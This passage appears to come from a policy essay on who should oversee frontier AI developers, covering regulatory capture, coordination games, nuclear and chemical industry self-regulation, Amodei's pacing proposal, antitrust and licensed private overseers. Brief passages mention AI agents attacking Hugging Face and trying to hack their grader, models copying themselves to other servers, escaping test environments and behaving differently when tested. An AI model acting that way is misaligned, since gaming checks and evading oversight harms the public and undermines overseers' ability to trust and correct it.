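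Customers also need to be able to judge how safe a product is. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that when buyers can't tell a sound used car from a bad one, they offer a price somewhere in between, so the owners of sound cars get too little and stop selling. An AI company that spends heavily on safety has a similar problem if nobody outside can tell. Developers know what data they used, which safety problems came up in training and how their models did on internal tests. They keep much of this to themselves, for some good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping their models secure. Outsiders can't easily check by building a similar model, because a state-of-the-art one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

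Companies may also have too little reason to fund safety research when their rivals can copy the results. Suppose a method for detecting dangerous behaviour in models would cost $60 million to develop and would save each of five developers $20 million. The five would save $100 million between them, but a company that funded the research alone would lose $40 million. Competition can make this worse because when more firms share a market, each sells less and recovers less of a fixed research cost.

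Insurers can sometimes solve this last problem without a government. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats such cooperation between insurers as the exception.

### Why the remedy might be a public body

Market failure is a reason to intervene, but it does not show who should intervene. Courts could make developers pay for the harm they cause, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* favours liability rules where harm to outsiders is large and information is poor. However, victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice when a developer, an application builder and a user all contributed to it.

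Liability also stops working when the damage exceeds what a company owns. Suppose a precaution costing $100 million would cut the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. It would reduce the expected harm by $500 million, five times its cost. But a company with assets of $50 billion can't lose more than that, so the precaution would save it only $50 million in expected payments, and it would rather take the risk. Insurance could help, since the insurer would charge the company for the risk in advance, but the state would still have to require it, because the company has no reason to insure against losses it will never have to pay.

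Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that governments need to intervene, either to reduce the costs of frontier AI to an acceptable level or to make developers bear them. An engineer can estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon, but whether the benefits justify that chance is a political judgement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no established mechanism for checking the risks that developers decide to accept before they release a model. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as believing that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

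This seems to be the best argument for a body that answers to voters, because technical experts or insurers could do much of the remaining work. But such a body may still do its work badly. AI capabilities improve from month to month, while major laws usually take years. A regulator can do harm if it acts on thin evidence, but it may act too late if it waits for more.

### A reply to the capture theorists

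Stigler thought a regulator would end up working for the industry it regulates. Daniel Carpenter, whose definition of capture Wei and colleagues adapted, and the historian David Moss accept that this happens, but think scholars and journalists diagnose it far too readily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they object above all to treating an industry's gains as proof that it arranged them, because nearly every regulation makes somebody richer.

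In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it created would come to see things as the railroads did. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of regulatory capture, but it shows only what one interested lawyer expected the commission to do.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between weak and strong capture. Suppose a safety law would bring society a net benefit of $10 billion a year without interference. If lobbying cuts the benefit to $6 billion, capture is weak and the public is still better off with the law. If lobbying turns the benefit into a loss of $1 billion, capture is strong and the public would do better to repeal the law or replace it. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common. If they are right, evidence that AI companies influenced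 a regulator is usually a reason to repair the regulator rather than do without one.

*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of their book, describes two chapters by other contributors that re-examine well-known cases. One covers the agency that supervised offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Some of its officials took bribes and excessive gifts, but its preference for energy production, which critics blamed on capture, had broad public support. The other covers a 1927 decision not to open more radio frequencies, which capture theorists had explained as a favour to existing broadcasters. But engineers, radio manufacturers and amateurs had also opposed the expansion, and some broadcasters were among its strongest supporters.

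To claim capture, Carpenter and Moss want a critic to do three things:

1. State what the public interest is, in terms that someone else could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry acted with the intent of bringing this about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

### The test applied to a White House working group

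Hatheway's objection to the proposed White House working group is a useful test case. The New York Times had reported in May 2026 that the group would bring together executives and officials to work out how the government might vet new models. Many people make the same objection under the name "capture", though Hatheway doesn't use the word.

She meets the first requirement reasonably well. She thinks the public interest requires independent institutes with stable funding that test models before and after release and publish the results. Someone could dispute this, for example by showing that company tests find the same problems sooner.

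The second requirement is harder to assess because the answer depends on what the proposal is compared with. A policy can fall short of the public interest without having moved away from it. The working group falls well short of what Hatheway wants, but she calls the proposal "a meaningful shift" from the administration's first year, which it spent dismantling earlier safety frameworks.

For the third, a critic would need evidence such as messages in which executives sought places in the group to weaken the review, and signs that officials changed their plans as a result. Hatheway offers no such evidence. It would be unfair to expect it in a short article about a group that didn't yet exist, but without it we can't rule out an innocent explanation, such as that officials wanted people who understood the models.

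Carpenter and Moss find that claims of capture very often lack this last step, and that critics tend to offer a motive instead. A chapter in the same book, *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), lists other reasons an agency's decisions might match an industry's wishes. One is that the industry and the public sometimes want the same thing, as AI developers and the public often do.

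### Influence without intent

Capture theorists can answer that companies rarely write down an intention to corrupt a regulator, so a test that requires proof of that intention will clear nearly everybody. Wallach calls Carpenter and Moss's definition "exceptionally demanding" and points out that they have doubts even about the Civil Aeronautics Board, the case they think comes closest to meeting it. Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard may miss some real capture, and accept this because they think false accusations are more common.

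A regulator can also favour an industry without anyone bribing or persuading it. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes how an American banking regulator proposed a rule in the middle of a lawsuit over Citibank's late fees. The rule classed the fees as interest, which freed the bank from California's restrictions on them, and the Supreme Court deferred to the rule. In 2003 the same regulator proposed further rules to override state laws. It received more than 2,700 letters. Most of those that weren't form letters opposed the rules, but the regulator kept the central provisions.

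Kwak doesn't claim that this meets the strict definition. The officials could plausibly argue that sparing banks from fifty sets of state rules would make credit cheaper. He asks why such arguments kept persuading them. According to ProMarket's summary, he answers that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people with higher status, and people they know socially. This can happen to an honest official who believes she is serving the public. Kwak (2016) admits in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that such influence is also very hard to prove.

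AI regulators seem especially vulnerable to this kind of influence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that capture can happen without corruption, because regulators find it hard not to defer to companies that know more than they do. Dickinson also cites rapid innovation and the concentration of resources in a few firms as reasons for this vulnerability. This complicates the public-interest account, because the companies' superior knowledge is one of its main reasons for having a regulator, but also makes the regulator depend on the companies.

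Legislators have the same difficulty. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and they used their accounts of AI's past and future to argue for particular kinds of regulation. A senator who adopted their view in good faith might have done so because she heard mainly from them or because the view was right, and we can't tell which from the make-up of the hearings.

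Carpenter and Moss's test is therefore a good standard for accusing someone of capture, but it is too strict for designing an oversight body. Legislators can make sure a body hears from people outside the industry without first proving that the industry means to mislead it.

### Elected control and public opinion

The British government put the case for elected control most directly in late 2026. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must stay in control of AI. The next day he added, in the 10 Downing Street statement *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". He proposed four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able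 to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have grounds for confidence that AI is a force for good.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" along these lines in November 2027. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. But his government doesn't yet have the elected control of frontier developers that it wants. He only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, and the institute has no legal power to compel them.

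Four days after Burnham's appearance, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles for responsible AI at a gathering that King Charles III convened. The Associated Press reported that representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. Like Burnham's, the principles require humans to stay in control. On the public-interest account, it still matters who applies them, because voters can remove a prime minister but not a king or a charity.

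Austin argues that any system for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. She thinks the existing US system fails because a few executives and officials make the decisions in private meetings, and she considers SAFA no more democratic than the federal government's improvised approach.

Austin also cites two polls. In one for the Wall Street Journal, 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI, and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to let safeguards catch up. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Apart from that phrase, she paraphrases the questions in both polls.

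Quinnipiac's question mentioned a drawback, so the 86% is stronger evidence of support than it would be if the question had mentioned none. But "independent safety standards" could come from a federal agency, a licensed private overseer or, according to its founders, SAFA, so supporters of very different bodies can cite the same 86%. If the Journal asked about AI development and data centres together, some people may have said yes mainly because they don't want a data centre nearby.

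Americans also tend to like regulation in general but distrust the government that would carry it out. In a Harris poll from around 2010 that Carpenter and Moss cite, 73% wanted stricter regulation of food safety and 69% wanted it for banks, at a time when fewer than 20% trusted the federal government. The AI polls show that many people want someone to restrain developers, but they don't show whom those people would trust to do it.

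### An agency modelled on the drug regulator

Supporters of a strong public body often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The AI Now Institute traced the agency's power to the rule that a company can't market a drug until the FDA approves it. This rule also deals with much of the information problem, because a company that withholds information from the FDA delays its own product. A testing institute, by contrast, has to ask for what it wants to know. The FDA can also ban rule-breakers from the industry and have border officials stop suspect imports.

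Deciding where the approval requirement should apply is harder in AI. The AI Now Institute notes that if the market includes every company that builds an AI system for its own use, then the retailer Walmart is an AI company. The Biden administration used a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training, which exempted every existing system because it was slightly above the largest model then in use. A threshold of this kind also doesn't account for how people use a model, which many of the risks depend on.

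Approval before sale may also come too late, because an AI model, unlike a drug locked in a laboratory, could harm the public before its release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early case for government standards, warned that a model could be stolen before then. A model could also cause harm during testing, for instance by copying itself to other servers and committing crimes from there. Leading companies already use systems internally that are more capable than those they sell. An AI agency would probably need some power over development and internal use, which FDA-style control of marketing wouldn't provide.

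Testing is also less reliable for AI models than for drugs. A study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models trained to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. They scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models, so a regulator using those tests could have approved them. Some models also behave differently when tested, and users keep finding abilities that the developer missed. The public would therefore learn less from a model's approval than from a drug's.

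American law is another obstacle. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of courts accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The AI Now Institute recommends that Congress spell out a new agency's powers to protect them from legal challenges. It also recognises that a law on a fast-changing technology has to stay somewhat flexible, and it is hard to do both. The model also leaves a risk of capture, partly because fees from drug companies pay for much of the FDA's work.

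### What UK AISI's warnings can show

Defenders of public bodies can point out that UK AISI publishes conclusions that developers might prefer not to see. For example, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute wrote to Burnham in November 2026 that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This contradicts any developer that claims to have safety under control, and a body that existed only to endorse the companies would be unlikely to have written it.

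The letter is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. It concerns the whole industry's techniques, so it needn't embarrass any one company or reduce its sales. Some developers say similar things, and Amodei had already called for a slower pace. A finding that a particular model was unfit for release, published against its maker's wishes, would be much stronger evidence of independence.

Published findings also don't show what an agency has withheld. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a captured agency does harm by withholding information, so it could release nine critical reports and suppress a tenth. The prime minister had also asked the institute to publish this letter, which supported a policy he was announcing. The letter is some evidence that UK AISI can speak independently of the companies, but not that it would contradict a minister.

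### Governments with aims of their own

A body can be free of industry influence and still not serve the public, because the government that controls it may want something else. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's position with that of President Trump, whose top priorities include winning the AI race against China. Austin reports that Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development down. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating several of the companies, explained the agency's position: "We need to win this SI [super intelligence] race absolutely." The government was pressing companies to go faster than some of them wanted, which is close to the opposite of industry capture.

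National security can distort oversight less visibly. One option in the White House proposal of May 2026 was to have the National Security Agency and other security officials oversee the review of new models. Such agencies know a lot about cyberattacks, but an agency that finds a model good at hacking may want to use it as well as guard against it. Hatheway fears that such a review would neglect privacy and the reliability of information. Other governments have also put national advantage first. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes a broad turn that year from AI safety towards innovation and competition, including in Britain.

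Carpenter and Moss's test wouldn't detect any of this, because it covers only action by an industry or another special interest. Supporters of the public-interest account can reply that voters may want their country to win the race, and can elect someone else if they don't. Whether this answers the objection depends on what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss mention two measures, what democratic majorities repeatedly choose and what would make people better off, but don't choose between them. If voters repeatedly endorsed a race that ended in disaster, it would be in the public interest by the first measure but not by the second.

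Elections also exclude people in other countries. American developers produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and Chinese developers 24.2%, but people almost everywhere use such models or could suffer from their misuse. A regulator that answered faithfully to American voters could still neglect everyone else. Burnham's compact would give other governments some say, but it would need the support of Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

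## The view that oversight serves coordination among developers

A developer that wants to slow down for safety can expect little help from a president who rejects guardrails, and if it slows down alone, it may lose customers and investors to rivals that don't. According to the coordination account, an overseer would help by holding those rivals back too. If this is right, companies could want an overseer without planning to capture it or caring much about the public.

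### A race between two companies

Imagine two developers, A and B, that must each choose between careful and fast development. The table gives their profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A is fast | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

A company that moves faster than its rival takes the market. When both move fast, neither gains on the other, and accidents and rushed products reduce their earnings.

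If A expects B to be careful, it earns 6 by being careful and 8 by being fast. If it expects B to be fast, it earns nothing by being careful and 2 by being fast. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so they earn 2 each when they could have earned 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, since A would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure B would keep its own.

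A penalty can solve this problem. If an overseer fines any fast company 3, a company that is fast alone keeps 5, less than the 6 it would earn by being careful. If B is fast, A loses 1 by being fast too and breaks even by being careful. Any penalty above 2 makes care the better choice for each company, whatever the other does. When the threat works, nobody pays the fine, and both companies earn 6 instead of 2. Each has a selfish reason to ask for the penalty, as long as its rival faces it too.

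The overseer also has to detect which companies are being fast. If it catches a fast company only a quarter of the time, the fine must exceed 8 to have the same effect.

How much power the overseer needs depends on how much a company gains by being the only fast one. If the only fast company earned 5 instead of 8, A would prefer to be careful as long as it was more than two-thirds sure that B would be careful too. An inspector both companies trusted might then be enough, without fines. People who disagree about whether AI oversight needs penalties may be disagreeing about the size of that gain.

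### Where the companies would stop

The game so far includes only the two companies. Suppose that even when both are careful, they do harm worth 10 to outsiders. Stricter precautions would cut the harm to 1 but leave each company with a profit of 4.

| Both companies are | Profit of each | Joint profit | Harm to outsiders | Joint profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
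| Strict | 4 | 8 | 1 | 7 |

A body that the companies ran for themselves would enforce care but not the strict level, because the strict level would cost them a combined 4. But it would save outsiders 9, so total welfare would be higher by 5. An industry body that cared only about profit and a regulator that cared about everyone would therefore both enforce care, but only the regulator would enforce the strict level. So we can't tell whether a body serves coordination or the public interest just from seeing it make an industry more careful.

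The companies would prefer the strict level if they bore enough of the harm themselves, through lawsuits, boycotts or a political backlash. If they bore half of it, care would leave them with 7 in total and the strict level would leave them with 7.5, so even their own body would choose the strict level. They would switch once they bore more than four-ninths of the harm. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI.

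### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and before the end of the year the American nuclear industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Plant owners had good reason to fear that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every nuclear plant, however well its owner ran it. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), after this shared risk.

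INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, and then gives the plant a rating. It keeps the ratings from the public but presents them to the industry's chief executives when they meet, so an executive whose plant has done badly has to face peers who know it. Rees thought this peer pressure mattered a great deal.

INPO's criticism wasn't always enough to make a company fix its problems. Philadelphia Electric did too little after INPO repeatedly criticised its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing report on the company's management, and the top executives soon left. In Rees's account, the Commission's power to close a plant supported INPO's influence, even when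 the Commission did nothing.

Plants had fewer emergency shutdowns as the 1980s went on, which suggests they were becoming safer. But the Commission had also tightened its rules after the accident, so we can't credit INPO with all the improvement. INPO would also be harder to copy in AI. Most electricity companies at the time had a local monopoly, so a careful one lost few customers to a careless one. In terms of the game, the reward for being fast alone was much closer to 6 than to 8.

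### A chemical industry code without sanctions

The chemical industry had its own disaster in 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. At the end of the decade the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to commit to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. But in the programme's early years companies reported on their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association didn't expel those that fell short.

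In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of the Responsible Care programme improved faster than other companies. They collected data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 companies. American plants have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox weighted these releases by how poisonous each chemical is, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

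King and Lenox found that the programme's members improved more slowly than non-members. They took this as evidence of opportunism, since a company could benefit from the programme's good name while leaving others to bear the expense of meeting its standards.

The study can't show what the members would have done without the programme. The companies that joined may have differed from the rest in ways the data didn't capture, and non-members may have copied the codes. Responsible Care also covered more than toxic releases. Still, if membership had made a large difference to pollution, a sample this size should have shown some of it.

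Both industries wrote their own standards after a disaster that frightened the public, so fear alone doesn't explain why one programme looks so much better than the other. The most obvious difference is that a nuclear executive who ignored the standards risked humiliation in front of his peers and, at worst, the closure of his plant, while a chemical company risked very little. But INPO also had an easier task, because it oversaw fewer companies and their plants were similar, so two cases can't prove that sanctions made the difference. They do suggest that an industry body can manage without fines of its own if its members take its criticism seriously and a public regulator can punish those who don't.

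### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three had ties to OpenAI. They thought that competition could lead companies to invest less in safety than they themselves would like. In their view, a company is more likely to cooperate if it:

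- trusts the others to do the same;
- gains more when everyone cooperates;
- loses less if the others let it down;
- gains less by letting them down;
- loses more when nobody cooperates.

Each of these except trust corresponds to a number in the game. Trust makes no difference while a lone fast company earns 8, because A would be fast even if it trusted B completely. Trust starts to matter when that reward falls below 6. Askell and her colleagues also warned against assuming that companies are in a race they can't escape, because that belief can make cooperation harder.

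By September 2026 the chief executive of a leading developer was publicly arguing for coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urged every frontier company to behave as if the incident had happened to it. Nuclear executives had reacted to Three Mile Island in much the same way, though that accident frightened the public far more.

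Pacing, as Amodei uses the word, means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders confirm this. He thought an extra year or two would be very valuable, because researchers can learn much more from current models than they could from those of 2023. His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
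2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. The evaluators check whether a company is doing what it promised, which corresponds to the overseer's task of noticing who is being fast in the game. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The history of Responsible Care supports him. Evaluators who can only report what they find may be enough if companies fear exposure as much as nuclear executives did, but a rival that expects to earn 8 by cheating may accept a bad report.

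Amodei recognised that a voluntary agreement would miss some companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile commentary, quotes his statement that regulation would work best because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". He wanted companies to start on their own only because laws take time. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, set speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally.

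Such limits would also be hard to check from outside. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares them with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which left out underground tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. To an outside observer, a data centre that is training its own successor looks the same as one that is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators might be able to tell the difference, but only in companies and countries that let them in.

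The same article describes a model of a two-player race in which both players sometimes prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will exploit it. The larger the winner's advantage, the less room there is for agreement. This is awkward for Amodei, because both he and the US government believe that the lead over China matters enormously. An American company might refuse to slow down for fear of losing that lead, even if it trusted its American rivals to slow down too.

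### Why an agreement on pace can look like a cartel

The game that explains why developers might need an overseer also describes a price-fixing cartel. If "careful" becomes "keep prices high" and "fast" becomes "cut prices", every number can stay the same. Each company wants to undercut the other, both do better if neither does, and a penalty for cheating holds the agreement together. Joint profit rises from 4 to 12 in both versions, and the companies' accounts wouldn't show whether the extra 8 came from avoiding accidents, as in a safety agreement, or from customers paying more or waiting longer for better products, as in a cartel.

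In American antitrust law, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that courts judge most such agreements by a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, and these can include agreements to limit output. Anthropic has argued that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Those details would make a pause work better, but also make it look more like a detailed agreement between competitors about when to sell.

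Amodei therefore wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) records that Anthropic had earlier asked regulators only for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination existing law allows.

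Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, replied within days, stressing that he spoke only for himself. He didn't name Anthropic, but *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they were asking for barriers to entry that would protect their position. The two requests do fit together as he suspected, because an exemption would let the established companies stop competing with each other, while costly rules could keep new companies out.

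They also fit together if Amodei is sincere. A pact that newcomers could ignore would soon collapse, so someone who really wanted to slow frontier development would ask for rules that bind everybody. Ferguson had other grounds for doubt. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August he cited near-weekly model releases as evidence of healthy competition. Amodei would probably see them as a sign of danger, so the two men disagree about what a good AI market looks like as well as about motives.

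Others were suspicious too. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", as The Indian Express reported. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts much of Amodei's diagnosis but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The two companies in the game start level, but in a real race a speed limit tends to preserve the leader's lead, so it hurts the leader less than anyone else.

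On 18 September four consumers filed a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs cite only public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or secret meetings. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew of the legal risk, but don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. A court has yet to decide whether public support for the same idea amounts to an agreement.

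Much safety cooperation needs no antitrust waiver, according to several current and former officials. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. In 2014 the department and the FTC announced that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* adds that the talks seemed to be about safety cooperation, not a general slowdown. Two senators have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about threats such as loss of control over AI systems. It remains unsettled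 whether companies may agree on how fast to develop AI.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts about this. Hardly any wanted Congress to create an antitrust exemption, but many thought agency guidance would help. One said industries had long used safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Developers who defended an agreement on pace might have to make much the same argument as the engineers.

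Some features would help distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel. Companies that wanted to prevent accidents would need to tell each other how a model escaped its test environment, but not what their next model will cost. They would tie any delay to a particular danger and end it once outsiders had confirmed that a safeguard worked, whereas a cartel profits as long as the restriction lasts. They would also let small developers join on the same terms. Mondaq gives companies similar advice, but adds that they should keep making their own decisions. That last condition is hard to reconcile with coordinated pacing, because it leaves each company to choose its own release dates.

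A law could avoid the problem, since a company that obeys a legal speed limit hasn't made a private agreement with its rivals. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation, on the grounds that major developers had shown they lacked the incentives to keep AI safe. In the game, a legislature could choose the strict level, while the companies' own body would stop at care. Developers who want only coordination therefore have reason to be wary of asking for a law, so Amodei's turn to legislation is some evidence that he wants more. The strength of that evidence depends on where his law would set the limits.

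### Zuckerberg's objection

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doubts that developers need to coordinate at all. In a September 2026 post, he argued that developers already have good commercial reasons to make their models trustworthy, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote, as Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* reports. Alignment means making an AI system behave as people intend. He added that companies are liable when their systems cause harm.

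Zuckerberg is in effect disputing the profits assumed in the game. If customers deserted careless developers, then when one company was fast and the other careful, the fast one might earn 5 instead of 8 and the careful one 3 instead of nothing. Each company would then earn more by being careful whatever the other did, so an overseer who only enforced care would add nothing.

Zuckerberg's evidence is that Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. This shows that a company can bear some delay on its own, though the only account of Meta's reasons is its own. Amodei partly agrees with Zuckerberg. He believes in a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because companies compete for staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned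 down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. The two men disagree about whether such pressures will be strong enough in the future.

Competitive incentives to be careful seem strongest where the customer is the one at risk. Users will abandon an agent that deletes their files, but they have much less reason to punish one that skilfully helps them attack a hospital, because it did what they asked. Liability is also a weak deterrent to the largest catastrophes. Even if Zuckerberg is right that competition makes companies careful, he hasn't shown that it would take them to the strict level.

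Zuckerberg proposes one precaution that could protect outsiders. He suggests that developers put most of their computing power into products for people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement" (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He says that Meta has committed to this and that others can too. But neither customers nor competitors can see how a company divides its computing power, so competitors would have to take Meta's word for it.

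## Private overseers licensed by government

Outsiders could verify Meta's claims only by looking inside the company. A government agency is the obvious body to do this, but Stigler would have expected it to end up serving the companies. Some people who share that worry but still want outside checks propose that governments license several private overseers, let them compete for developers' business, and revoke the licences of those that do the job badly.

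### Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark released the first version of this idea in December 2019, after Hadfield had written with Askell and Brundage about cooperation between developers. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) sets out the current version. Clark works for Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

Hadfield and Clark see two gaps in existing regulation. First, legislatures and agencies struggle to turn general aims into technical requirements, especially for systems whose behaviour even their designers can't fully predict. Second, because governments therefore tend to leave the details to standards organisations, industry ends up making choices about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for efficiency. Hadfield and Clark think officials who answer to citizens should make those choices.

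In this model, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a limit on how many fraudulent transactions banks approve or a reasonably low number of accidents involving self-driving cars. Private regulators work out how to achieve it and apply for a licence by showing that their methods succeed. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one. The government keeps auditing the regulators and can withdraw their licences.

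A private regulator of banks might build software that samples a bank's transactions and checks how the bank's AI systems handled them. Hadfield and Clark think regulation will need tools of this kind and that governments are unlikely to build them. A private regulator could also get licences in several countries, which might spread common methods without a treaty. Hadfield and Clark don't claim this approach would work everywhere.

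### Ball's voluntary version

Dean Ball reached a similar design through public choice economics, which treats officials as people with their own interests. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and have poor political incentives. Private overseers would deal with the same well-informed companies as a public agency, but they could pay enough to attract equally knowledgeable staff.

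Hadfield and Clark would make oversight compulsory, whereas Ball would let developers opt in. Under Ball's proposal, a developer that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for injury or damage) over what users do with its models. If a fraudster used a certified model to rob pensioners, the victims could still sue the fraudster but generally not the developer. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would apply as before.

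Ball wants the overseers to examine companies instead of individual models, because developers now change their models almost weekly. Examining companies would also cover systems they use only internally. And an overseer could pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

An opt-in system can't demand very much, because a developer will stay out if certification costs more than the lawsuits it avoids. Protection from lawsuits is also worth the same whichever overseer grants it, so a developer gains more by choosing a lenient one. Suppose the protection saves a developer $300 million a year, and the required precautions cost $200 million under a strict overseer and $50 million under a lenient one. The developer gains $100 million with the strict overseer and $250 million with the lenient one.

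Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom". He considers several overseers essential so that governments can find out which approach works. He wrote the proposal as a fellow of Fathom, which later sponsored California's bill and hoped to become an overseer under it, though he says the views are his own.

### Who chooses the overseer

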